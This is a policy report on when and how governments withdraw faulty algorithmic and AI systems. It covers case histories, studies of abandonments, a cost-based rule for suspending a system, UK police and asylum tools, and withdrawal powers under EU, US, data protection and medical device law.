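In the seven cases, strong evidence against a system did not reliably lead to a quick withdrawal. Australian officials had legal advice against income averaging before Robodebt began, but the government took about five years to stop it. Oregon decided to drop its child-welfare tool two weeks after a news investigation of a similar tool in Pennsylvania, according to Johnson and colleagues.

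The table treats a warning as credible once someone with relevant knowledge had identified a specific fault and told the authorities or the public.

| Case | First credible warning | Trigger | Time from warning to withdrawal | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014: legal advice to Social Services | Lawsuits, which led to the Solicitor-General's opinion | About 5 years | Legal advice and tribunal rulings |
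| Arkansas | October 2016: a coding fault emerges at trial | A state court ruling | 19 months | Defective public notice |
| England's grades | July 2020: a former official warns ministers | Results day and the protests | 2 to 7 weeks | Known error rates, then visible individual cases |
| Illinois | Date unknown | Implausible scores and missed deaths | Unknown | Inaccuracy |
| Oregon | April 2022: news investigation | Probably the same investigation | 2 months | Racial gaps, measured on another tool |
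| Pittsburgh | April 2022: the same investigation | None | Still in use | Disputed racial gaps, some signs of benefit |
| Sweden | 2018: the inspectorate's report | Probably the data protection inquiry | 7 years | Unequal selection |
| Amsterdam | Summer 2023: the live pilot | The pilot's results | A few months | Unequal error, inconclusive |
| Claude, February 2026 | None: a dispute over contract terms | Anthropic's refusal of a new clause | 3 days from the ultimatum | No new fault |
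| Claude, June 2026 | June 2026: Amazon's report of a bypass | The same report | Days | A security test of disputed importance |

Illinois used its tool from 2015 to 2017, according to Redden and colleagues, so any delay there was under three years.

Some of the starting dates are debatable. If the Participation Council's letter of March 2022 counts as the first warning in Amsterdam, the city took 20 months. If unpublished advice to one department should not count against the whole Australian government, the period there could start with the tribunal ruling of March 2017, which still makes it 32 months.

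The delay depended less on the strength of the evidence than on who could see the harm and who had the power to act on it. In Australia and Sweden, the affected people were scattered and the agencies kept the most damaging material to themselves. Both governments stopped only after a court or regulator with legal power over them started asking questions. In England, a whole year group saw the model's output on the same morning. The two Claude orders were quick because officials who already wanted to act could do so without persuading anyone else.

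### Three wider studies

Ten outcomes are too few to establish a pattern, but three studies are broader. Redden and colleagues asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly between February and September 2020. They examined 12 systems closely and interviewed 23 people. They found 61 paused or cancelled systems. Authorities banned 18 of these before any known use, many of them facial recognition systems, and stopped another 31 after putting them into use. Of those 31, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

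Across all 61 systems, the most common factor in withdrawal was an agency's own doubt that the system worked, which played a part in 31 decisions. Civil society criticism played a part in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. (A decision could have several factors.) Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans rather than lawsuits. Among the seven cases, doubts about performance were central only in Illinois and, to some extent, Amsterdam. The count of 31 may be too high, because an agency might find it easier to admit that a system works badly than that it treats people unfairly.

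Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. They chose cases that came from different fields and had enough public records for a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16, so the researchers could make some comparison between the two groups. The count of 24 is generous because it includes any product that at least one customer had dropped.

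They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery of the system or its harm, diagnosis of what it does, dissemination of the criticism, dialogue with the organisation, a decision, and "death", when the organisation winds the system down and people seek redress. Pupils in England got from discovery to a decision in four days, while journalists in Sweden needed three years for the diagnosis.

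Organisations chose to end most of the 24 systems themselves. Those that a court or government body ended took much longer, often several years. People tend to sue organisations that have already refused to change, so this delay doesn't show that going to court is a mistake. Highly visible online criticism usually got a faster response, and complaints that a company settled in private seldom led to a fix. These are patterns in 40 hand-picked cases, not measured effects.

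Chappidi and Singh searched AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the field describing each organisation's response, and found 143 entries. After removing 52 that did not involve an AI system or were not real abandonments, they had 91 abandonments from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of these (85 per cent), the system was already in use.

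Concerns about bias and about privacy each contributed to 41 of the 91. For factors other than ethical concerns, the text and the summary table differ slightly:

| Factor | Count in the text | Count in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or protest from affected people and critics | 48 | 45 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 |
| Technical and development problems | 26 | 23 |
| Limited money, staff or computing power | 4 | 4 |
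| Changes in the organisation's priorities | 3 | 10 |

The differences change only the order of the last two rows.

Only half the systems in Redden and colleagues' sample had been in use, and much of the gap between that share and the 85 per cent figure comes from the sample's 18 advance bans. Without them, 31 of the remaining 43 cancellations, or 72 per cent, came after the agency had started using the system.

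### Withdrawals that nobody reports

All three studies rely heavily on public records, so they share the seven histories' bias towards withdrawals that made the news. Suppose agencies withdraw 100 systems in a year, 20 after a newspaper investigation and 80 quietly. Researchers might find 18 of the first group and 8 of the second. Withdrawals that followed a newspaper investigation would then make up 69 per cent of the sample, although they are 20 per cent of the total. The studies show that media coverage is a common trigger among publicly known withdrawals, but they can't show how common it is among all withdrawals.

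The samples also overlap. Johnson and colleagues searched the same incident database as Chappidi and Singh, and the cases Johnson and colleagues studied include Arkansas, Oregon and England's grades. Redden and colleagues' cases include Robodebt and Illinois. Some of the agreement between the studies and the seven histories therefore comes from counting the same events again.

In Chappidi and Singh's survey of practitioners, respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five others that they thought their organisations should have dropped but did not. One respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted a solution that used AI.

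Even when a withdrawal is public, the stated reason may be incomplete. Critics had raised concerns about misinformation from Alpaca, a language model that Stanford University researchers built. When Stanford took the model down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

### Four grounds for withdrawal

The usual triggers for withdrawing an AI system are a poor guide to when it should be withdrawn. An official needs to know what kind of fault the system has, because she may weigh its benefits against only some kinds of fault.

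*Unlawfulness* leaves the least room for weighing a system's benefits. Robodebt's debts would have been invalid even if the scheme had saved as much money as its designers hoped. Benefits can matter where the law weighs them. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that looked for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. That right permits intrusions that are proportionate to a legitimate purpose, so a more limited system might have survived. Benefits can also be a reason for a court to delay its order, as the judge in Arkansas might have done. But a system's usefulness doesn't entitle an official to keep it when they know it is unlawful.

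*Inaccuracy* leaves the most room for judgment, because every way of making decisions produces mistakes. The decision should depend on how the system's errors compare with those of its fallback, preferably on the same cases. The Colorado trial of child-welfare scores provided such a comparison, but Ofqual had none for the teachers' grades that replaced its model. If a system's scores are as implausible as those in Illinois, an official doesn't need to wait for a comparison.

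*Unequal error* allows only a limited trade-off, since one group may be harmed while others benefit. Suppose a new fraud score cuts wrongful investigations from 500 a year to 300 but raises those of migrants from 100 to 150. Migrants are then worse off than under the old process. If the score had instead cut their number from 100 to 80, they might still be wrongly investigated more often than others, but withdrawing the score would hurt them too. An official therefore needs figures for each group under both the system and its fallback, as Amsterdam had. Discrimination law may also forbid the difference, whatever the overall benefit.

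*Inability to explain* matters most when people need to contest a loss. In Arkansas, officials could not tell people why their care hours had fallen. Courts also ruled against a system that set home-care budgets in Idaho, partly on grounds of due process, the right to a fair procedure. Johnson and colleagues report that the recipients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to secure a settlement. An agency could reasonably use an opaque model to choose which paid claims to audit later, if the audit costs the claimant nothing. But it shouldn't use one to cut someone's care, however accurate the model is on average, because the person can't show that their case is an exception.

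### A rule for deciding under doubt

An official usually has to act before she knows whether a fault is real. A simple rule can show what she is weighing, though no agency in the seven cases used one. Take the director of the invented benefits office, who suspects that her fraud score is wrongly flagging people just out of hospital. She needs five estimates:

- *p*, the chance that the fault is real
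- *H*, the net harm each week if it is real and the score stays on
- *B*, the benefit lost each week if it is not real and she switches the score off
- *T*, the number of weeks she needs to find out
- *K*, the cost of switching to the fallback

If she leaves the score on, the expected loss is *pHT*. If she suspends it, she pays *K* whatever happens and also loses *BT* if the score turns out to be sound, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*BT* + *K*. Suspending is better when

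*p* > (*BT* + *K*) / ((*H* + *B*)*T*)

Suppose that, in hundreds of dollars, *H* is 200 and *B* is 50, and that an investigation takes 8 weeks. If the switch costs 100, the threshold is (400 + 100) ÷ 2,000, or 0.25. If it costs 300, the threshold is 0.35. If the director thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fault is real, leaving the score on has an expected loss of 480. Suspending it has an expected loss of 380 if the switch costs 100 and 580 if it costs 300. On the same evidence, she should suspend the score in the first case and keep it on in the second.

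A longer investigation lowers the threshold for suspending the system, because *K* is paid only once while the harm continues every week. Officials often want to finish investigating before they stop anything, which makes sense if they will have an answer in a fortnight. But with the expensive fallback and a 26-week investigation, the threshold falls from 0.35 to about 0.25, so the director should suspend the score after all. By this reasoning, the months that Australian officials spent seeking further advice on Robodebt were a reason to suspend it in the meantime.

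The estimates are easy to skew. The office bears *K* and notices the loss of *B*, but *H* falls on claimants. If the director counts only a quarter of their harm, *H* falls to 50 and the threshold with the cheap fallback rises from 0.25 to about 0.63. She would then wait until she was fairly sure of the fault. People outside the office, preferably including some whom the score can flag, should therefore help estimate the harm.

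The formula handles irreversible harm badly. The office can repay a month's rent, but it can't undo an eviction or a death, and a small chance of either may justify suspending a system that looks worth keeping on average. The formula also doesn't account for whether the harm is distributed fairly. Two systems with the same *H* would get the same answer even if one spread the harm thinly and the other put all of it on disabled people. Once lawyers or a court have settled that a system is unlawful, the formula no longer applies.

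The director's figure for *p* will be a guess. She can run the calculation with a low guess and a high one, and if the answer is the same for both, she doesn't need a better estimate. If the answers differ, a quick check of 50 flagged claims might be more useful than another month of argument.

### Repair or withdrawal: the police face search

The rule leaves out a third option, repair. British police tried it with a face-search system and reversed the change within about a month.

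Police officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores how closely each photograph matches and returns those above a threshold. The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing and immigration, reports that police make around 25,000 such searches a month in its *Summary* (2025) of tests it had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. A trained user and an investigating officer are supposed to check every possible match and treat it as a lead rather than as evidence.

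Home Office tests had found signs of bias in 2022, with more false positives among women. The laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold the following month.

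The bias was large. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports false positive rates of 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would wrongly match about 550 people if all of them were Black and 4 if all were white.

The forces' complaint also had some substance. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, or 420 fewer in every 1,000 searches. The harm depends on how many of those 420 had included the right person, which the police do not appear to have published. If false matches were as rare as in tests, they can't explain most of the fall, so the higher threshold probably hid many genuine suspects. False matches may be more common in real searches, though, because pictures can be blurred and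 the database is very large.

The council had evidence that the higher threshold produced fewer leads, but it had not measured the effect on correct identifications. It could have kept the higher threshold as the default and allowed the lower one for murders or missing children, with a second trained person checking the result. That would have preserved some of the lower threshold's benefit in the cases where it mattered most. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

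Police chiefs relied instead on human checks. DESIblitz reported that the council's lead for the database said the reversal was "made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and was confident that existing safeguards dealt with the bias. But the Home Office did not announce until December 2025 that it had asked for an inspection of how police used the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectors' November 2026 report, which found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and that officers had relied on one too heavily in a few cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people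 police had questioned because of a wrong match.

The reversal stayed out of public view for more than a year. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, didn't learn of it until late November 2025, so it couldn't have prompted a withdrawal over the bias before then. The ICO called this delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

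Complete withdrawal would have been hard to justify on this evidence. When the right person was in the database, the software returned their photograph in more than 99 per cent of test searches, and the alternatives, such as asking witnesses, also produce wrong identifications. The higher threshold was a good repair because it addressed a measured fault and left the system partly useful, but people who disliked its drawbacks could undo it quietly. The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Publishing the setting and requiring a stated reason for any change would have made the repair harder to reverse.

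Essex Police took a more cautious approach with live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force stopped using it after academics found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. By March 2026 the force had revised its policies and updated the software, and was ready to resume, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). It is easier for one force to stop using its cameras for a few months than for every force to stop using a national search tool. But Essex Police protected the public better by making its changes before it scanned anyone else.

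### The Home Office's asylum tools

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, called on the Home Office to suspend two AI tools that caseworkers use when deciding asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions and policy in the applicant's country. Both write new text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, so either can omit or misstate an important fact.

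The evidence against the summaries is mainly about accuracy. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 9 per cent of summaries in a 2025 pilot were so inaccurate or incomplete that the Home Office removed them from the trial. It also reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, after the wider launch. Of these, 22 per cent failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there.

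The Open Rights Group objected that 203 summaries were only about 0.3 per cent of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. That small share matters less than it seems, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first stage was probably between 17 and 28 per cent, well above the pilot's figure. The larger problem is that outsiders don't know how the specialists chose the summaries or what counted as a failure, which could be anything from a missing date of birth to a missing account of torture.

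Caseworkers may never notice what a summary left out unless they read the whole transcript, and doing that leaves little time saved. This weakens a defence the Home Office could offer, that a person still makes the decision and can read the transcript. Summaries written by caseworkers contain mistakes too, so a fair test would compare both kinds on the same interviews. The Home Office does not appear to have published such a comparison, or failure rates by nationality or language, so outsiders cannot judge whether the errors affect some groups more than others. It has also refused to release the tools' prompts, which makes their mistakes harder to explain. No court has ruled on whether the tools are lawful.

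The benefits are also uncertain. The Open Rights Group found that average monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the time between interview and decision had risen by 29 per cent. Many things other than the tools could explain these changes, but the figures show no sign of a large benefit that suspending the tools would lose.

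The decision rule favours suspending the summaries. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, and appeals won't correct every mistake. Going back to the transcripts would probably be easy, because they already exist and caseworkers used to work from them. If the weekly harm from a real fault were ten times the weekly benefit and switching had almost no downside, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. Given the specialists' results, it is hard to argue that the chance of a serious fault is lower than that. The Home Office could change this conclusion by showing that most failures were trivial, or that caseworkers catch them before deciding.

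There is less evidence of error for the policy search tool, but only because the Home Office has stopped testing it, as Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August. Without tests, the Home Office won't find out whether the tool misleads caseworkers, so it can't defend leaving the tool on as a temporary step until better evidence arrives. It should either resume testing or have caseworkers search the country documents themselves.

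## Who has the power to order a withdrawal

The Open Rights Group can ask the Home Office to suspend its asylum tools, but can't force it to. The power to order a withdrawal lies with the organisations that build and use a system, with regulators and courts, and sometimes with senior politicians, as the two orders against Claude showed. Each needs different evidence, and some act much faster than others. European lawmakers have postponed some of the powers they created specifically for AI.

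### The duty to suspend in EU law

The EU's AI Act places the first duty on the people closest to the system. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used to decide who gets public benefits or to grade students. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the developer and the regulator. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. (In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system from reaching new customers. "Recall" means taking it back from existing ones or disabling it.)

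"Reason to think" is a low standard. The director of the invented benefits office put the chance of a real fault in her fraud score at 30 per cent, and under the decision rule she was to keep it on if the fallback was expensive. Under Article 26, a cluster of complaints from people just out of hospital might be enough to require a suspension. That protects claimants from an office that keeps asking for more proof. But the duty applies regardless of the consequences of a suspension, so a mistaken suspicion could force an agency to switch off a child-welfare score that prevents injuries. The deployer also judges for itself whether it has reason to act.

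Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as benefits and education were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

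The rules will cover a high-risk system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that buys a fraud-scoring system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for about three years before Article 26 obliges anyone to suspend it.

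### The American deadline of April 2026

US federal agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that lacks a set of minimum practices. The requirement comes from memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to adopt them.

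An official applying this rule only has to check whether someone has done the required work, not estimate the chance of a fault. But a harmful system with complete paperwork can stay in use. The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt or the Arkansas care algorithm even if federal agencies had run them. The appeals the memo requires cover only individual decisions, not the agency's choice to keep the system.

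For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that neither the monitoring plan nor the independent review was finished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an updated inventory.

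Some agencies met the deadline by deciding that a use was not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, which seems reasonable because a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of the agencies' lists for 2025, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies had ruled out another 110 in categories that are presumed high-impact under the memo. Hiring is one of those categories, but the Office of Personnel Management has advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably doesn't qualify as high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*.

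Homeland Security published its update in July, about three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department's border agency downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers without explanation and deleted what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices, so an agency can relabel a tool as a pilot instead of suspending it.

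ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted this, but ICE may equally have found that the score didn't work, as Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed.

### Waivers

An agency can also keep a system that does not follow the minimum practices by granting itself a waiver. Under the memo, its chief AI officer must find in writing that, for a specific system, meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the finding every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

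Agencies have rarely used waivers. One of the few that FedScoop found was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the tool may not have needed one because the Department of Energy had classed it as not high-impact. Agencies probably prefer to reclassify a system as not high-impact because that removes all the requirements at once.

Homeland Security has since given its own chief AI officer a much broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a prohibition with "its own off switch" is hardly a prohibition. He objected that the waivers have no expiry date and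 need neither independent review nor notice to Congress.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the department waives a minimum practice for high-impact AI. They offer less protection when the department waives a prohibition that exists only in its own directive.

### European regulators

Data protection authorities have the strongest power that already applies to most AI systems in Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data. A risk score can't run without personal data, so a ban takes the score out of use. The authority has to show a breach of data protection law but doesn't have to show that the score is inaccurate. The organisation can challenge the ban in court.

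A ban can take effect quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. But authorities choose which cases to pursue, and the Swedish authority closed its inquiry into the benefit-fraud model once the agency had stopped using it.

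The AI Act gives a second power to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and legal. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the procedure. Suppose a company sells the same fraud score to 40 towns, and an authority suspects that the score unfairly flags disabled claimants. The authority first checks whether the score complies with the Act, working with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If it doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.

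If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or recall the score in its own country, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the score breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. Authorities elsewhere in the EU must then restrict the score too. The company has a right to know the reasons and normally to be heard before the authority acts.

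Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation, which could easily take longer than all the later steps. The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but the authority must find a breach of the Act, and the high-risk requirements that would cover a fraud score are not yet in force. For now, it can act mainly on prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and on duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In September, Denmark's authority announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Until at least December 2027, someone who wants the 40 towns' score stopped would usually do better to complain to the data protection authority.

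The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, takes the place of the national authority when a developer builds a system on its own general-purpose model. In the case of the benefits office's chat assistant, the AI Office would supervise the company that supplies it, while the benefits office would stay under national supervision. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months just to reply whether it will. Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decisions are legal.

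### General-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that officials can demand technical access to a model, including its source code, for such an evaluation. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse.

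The Commission can talk to the developer first but doesn't have to. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), developers have the same procedural rights as companies facing market surveillance. A developer could therefore expect to see the reasons for a recall, whereas Anthropic said the US order of June 2026 gave it no specific details of the government's concern. Those rights slow down a recall, which matters if people are already using a model to attack hospitals or banks.

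The Commission may soon test these powers for the first time. In October, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) described two incidents that could lead to the first major case under the Act. The Commission had earlier refused to say what prompted an extraordinary meeting on AI safety, and it does not appear to have opened a formal investigation yet.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. So although the Commission could order a developer to recall a model already on sale, it could probably do little about one that causes damage during earlier testing, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

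### The Danish police intelligence system

Intelligence agencies are largely outside the rules described so far. The AI Act doesn't cover national security, and the American memo exempts these agencies from its minimum practices. Their AI systems are also secret, so newspapers and claimants can rarely draw attention to problems.

In Denmark, an inspector had the power to get an AI system withdrawn. The country's intelligence oversight body, TET, has access to the services' records. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Årsredegørelse 2024* describes its checks, such as whether military intelligence deletes data on time. In July 2026 it emerged that PET, the police intelligence service, had lost the use of an AI system, possibly in 2025, after TET found problems with it. The system was a language model that had stored personal data, which staff could retrieve by prompting it, according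 to a Danish post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*.

Who ordered the closure is less certain. Støyva (2026), in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, credits the oversight body, TET, with closing the system, while PulseAugur's headline credits PET. The difference matters because an inspector that can only recommend a closure needs the service to agree. In either case, TET could find the fault because it was allowed to inspect the system.

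A watchdog with access may still not stop anything. In September 2026, the Dutch watchdog warned that AI was spreading through the country's two intelligence services faster than the safeguards (The Hague Insider, *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services*, 2026). A general warning like this leaves the services to decide what, if anything, to switch off.

### Courts and the SyRI judgment

A court can order any public body to stop using an AI system, but only after someone sues, and that person usually has to prove their case. This is hard if the government keeps the system's workings secret. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, mainly because its workings were secret.

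SyRI let public bodies combine records on people's work, taxes, housing, benefits, debts and more. Software compared these records with a risk model and produced a list of people worth investigating. Nobody had to tell people they were on the list. Human rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued in 2018. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection.

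On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law on SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights and could not be applied. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law allowed a serious intrusion into private life without enough transparency for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified, or whether the model was biased against poorer people or migrants. The two sides disagreed even about whether SyRI learned from data, and the judges could not settle the question because the government had not given them the information. The government did not appeal.

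The Dutch court ruled against SyRI without finding that it discriminated or made mistakes, because the government had to show that the intrusion was justified and had withheld the information needed to check. In Arkansas, by contrast, recipients' lawyers found the coding faults only after getting the algorithm's designer to testify. The Dutch approach is fairer to people who can't inspect the system used to judge them.

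Under this approach, a court may stop an accurate system because its operators were secretive, although they can avoid this by letting an independent expert examine the system in confidence. The approach also depends on a right that requires the government to justify itself, and American plaintiffs often have to rely on narrower grounds, such as the missing public notice in Arkansas. Even in the Dutch case, the claimants waited almost two years for a judgment, and SyRI remained lawful in the meantime.

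### How medical devices compare

Medicine has a much older system for withdrawing faulty products. In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally start recalls themselves. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious injury or death, it can order the company to immediately stop distributing the device and tell hospitals to stop using it. The FDA must offer the company a hearing within ten days, and can then order a recall.

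In this system, a "recall" can mean a correction, such as a software update, as well as a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6 per cent, were involved in a total of 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

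These figures show that stopping or correcting an AI product can be routine. They don't show that medical AI is unusually dangerous, since some of the recalls may have been minor software fixes, and a company that looks hard for faults will report more of them. Redden and colleagues found only 31 government systems across four parts of the world that authorities had stopped after putting them into use. Public agencies probably fix or drop many more, but unlike device makers, they seldom have to tell anyone.

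The comparison has limits. A doctor can often tell within days that a scan was misread, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim may look correct until someone appeals. Device makers also face lawsuits from injured patients, which gives them a financial reason to act early that a welfare department may lack.

### Systems that nobody has reported

The researchers could count recalls because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Governments often have no reliable list of their own AI systems, and nobody outside an agency can order the agency to withdraw a system they don't know about.

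California's agencies must report each year to the state's technology department on their use of high-risk automated decision systems. The state reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some it had failed to report the year before, according to Khari Johnson (2026) in *California admits using high-risk AI*. Six seems low for a government of that size, though that depends on how agencies interpret "high-risk". An agency that classes its system as low-risk escapes scrutiny, and outsiders can't challenge the classification if the system isn't on the list.

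The federal inventories have the same weakness. FedScoop found that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before its public inventory listed it as deployed. A person whose answers were mistranslated during that year would have had little reason to suspect the tool. The inventories also leave out the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon doesn't have to list its individual uses.

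An audit of contracts and payments would probably find more systems than a questionnaire, because an agency has to pay for its software even if it misjudges how risky that software is. The audit would miss tools that an agency's own staff wrote, such as Robodebt at Human Services.

### Deciding inside or outside

The main powers compare as follows.

| Who decides | What they need | How fast | Who can reverse it |
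|---|---|---|---|
| EU deployer, from December 2027 | Reason to think the system may endanger people | Without undue delay | The deployer |
| US federal agency | A missing minimum practice | Deadline of 3 April 2026 | Its chief AI officer can waive the requirement |
| Data protection authority | A breach of data protection law | Days in an emergency | A national court |
| Market surveillance authority | A breach of the AI Act | Up to 15 working days after an evaluation of any length | A national court |
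| European Commission, for general-purpose models | A breach or a serious systemic risk | No fixed period | The EU's Court of Justice |
| Court | A legal fault | Often years | A higher court |
| FDA | Probable serious injury or death | At once, with a hearing within ten days | A federal court |

One argument for letting the organisation decide is that its staff see complaints first, know which other work depends on the system, and can switch it off the same day. A judge who doesn't know how payments are processed may halt the use of a fraud score without realising that honest claimants will also go unpaid. In Arkansas, the injunction left new applicants without care.

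But the people with this knowledge often have the most to lose by using it. Robodebt's officials had defended the scheme, and Sweden's agency rejected its inspectorate's finding and kept its own test results secret. Under the American memo, a single job carries this conflict, because a chief AI officer must promote the use of AI and also decides which systems may skip the safeguards.

Outsiders don't have to defend past decisions, but they need information that insiders control, which can take years to get. Some also have their own motives, and an official who can stop a system overnight without publishing evidence can just as easily do so for a bad reason as a good one. One judge found that the February order against Claude was punishment for criticism, although an appeals court upheld a related designation.

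The device rules suggest a way to divide the work. Insiders could suspend a system on fairly weak evidence, but would have to report every suspension to an outside body within ten working days. Someone who had not built or championed the system would then decide whether it could restart. If the insiders refused to act, the outside body could order a suspension itself. That order would lapse after a few weeks unless the body published technical reasons that a court could review.

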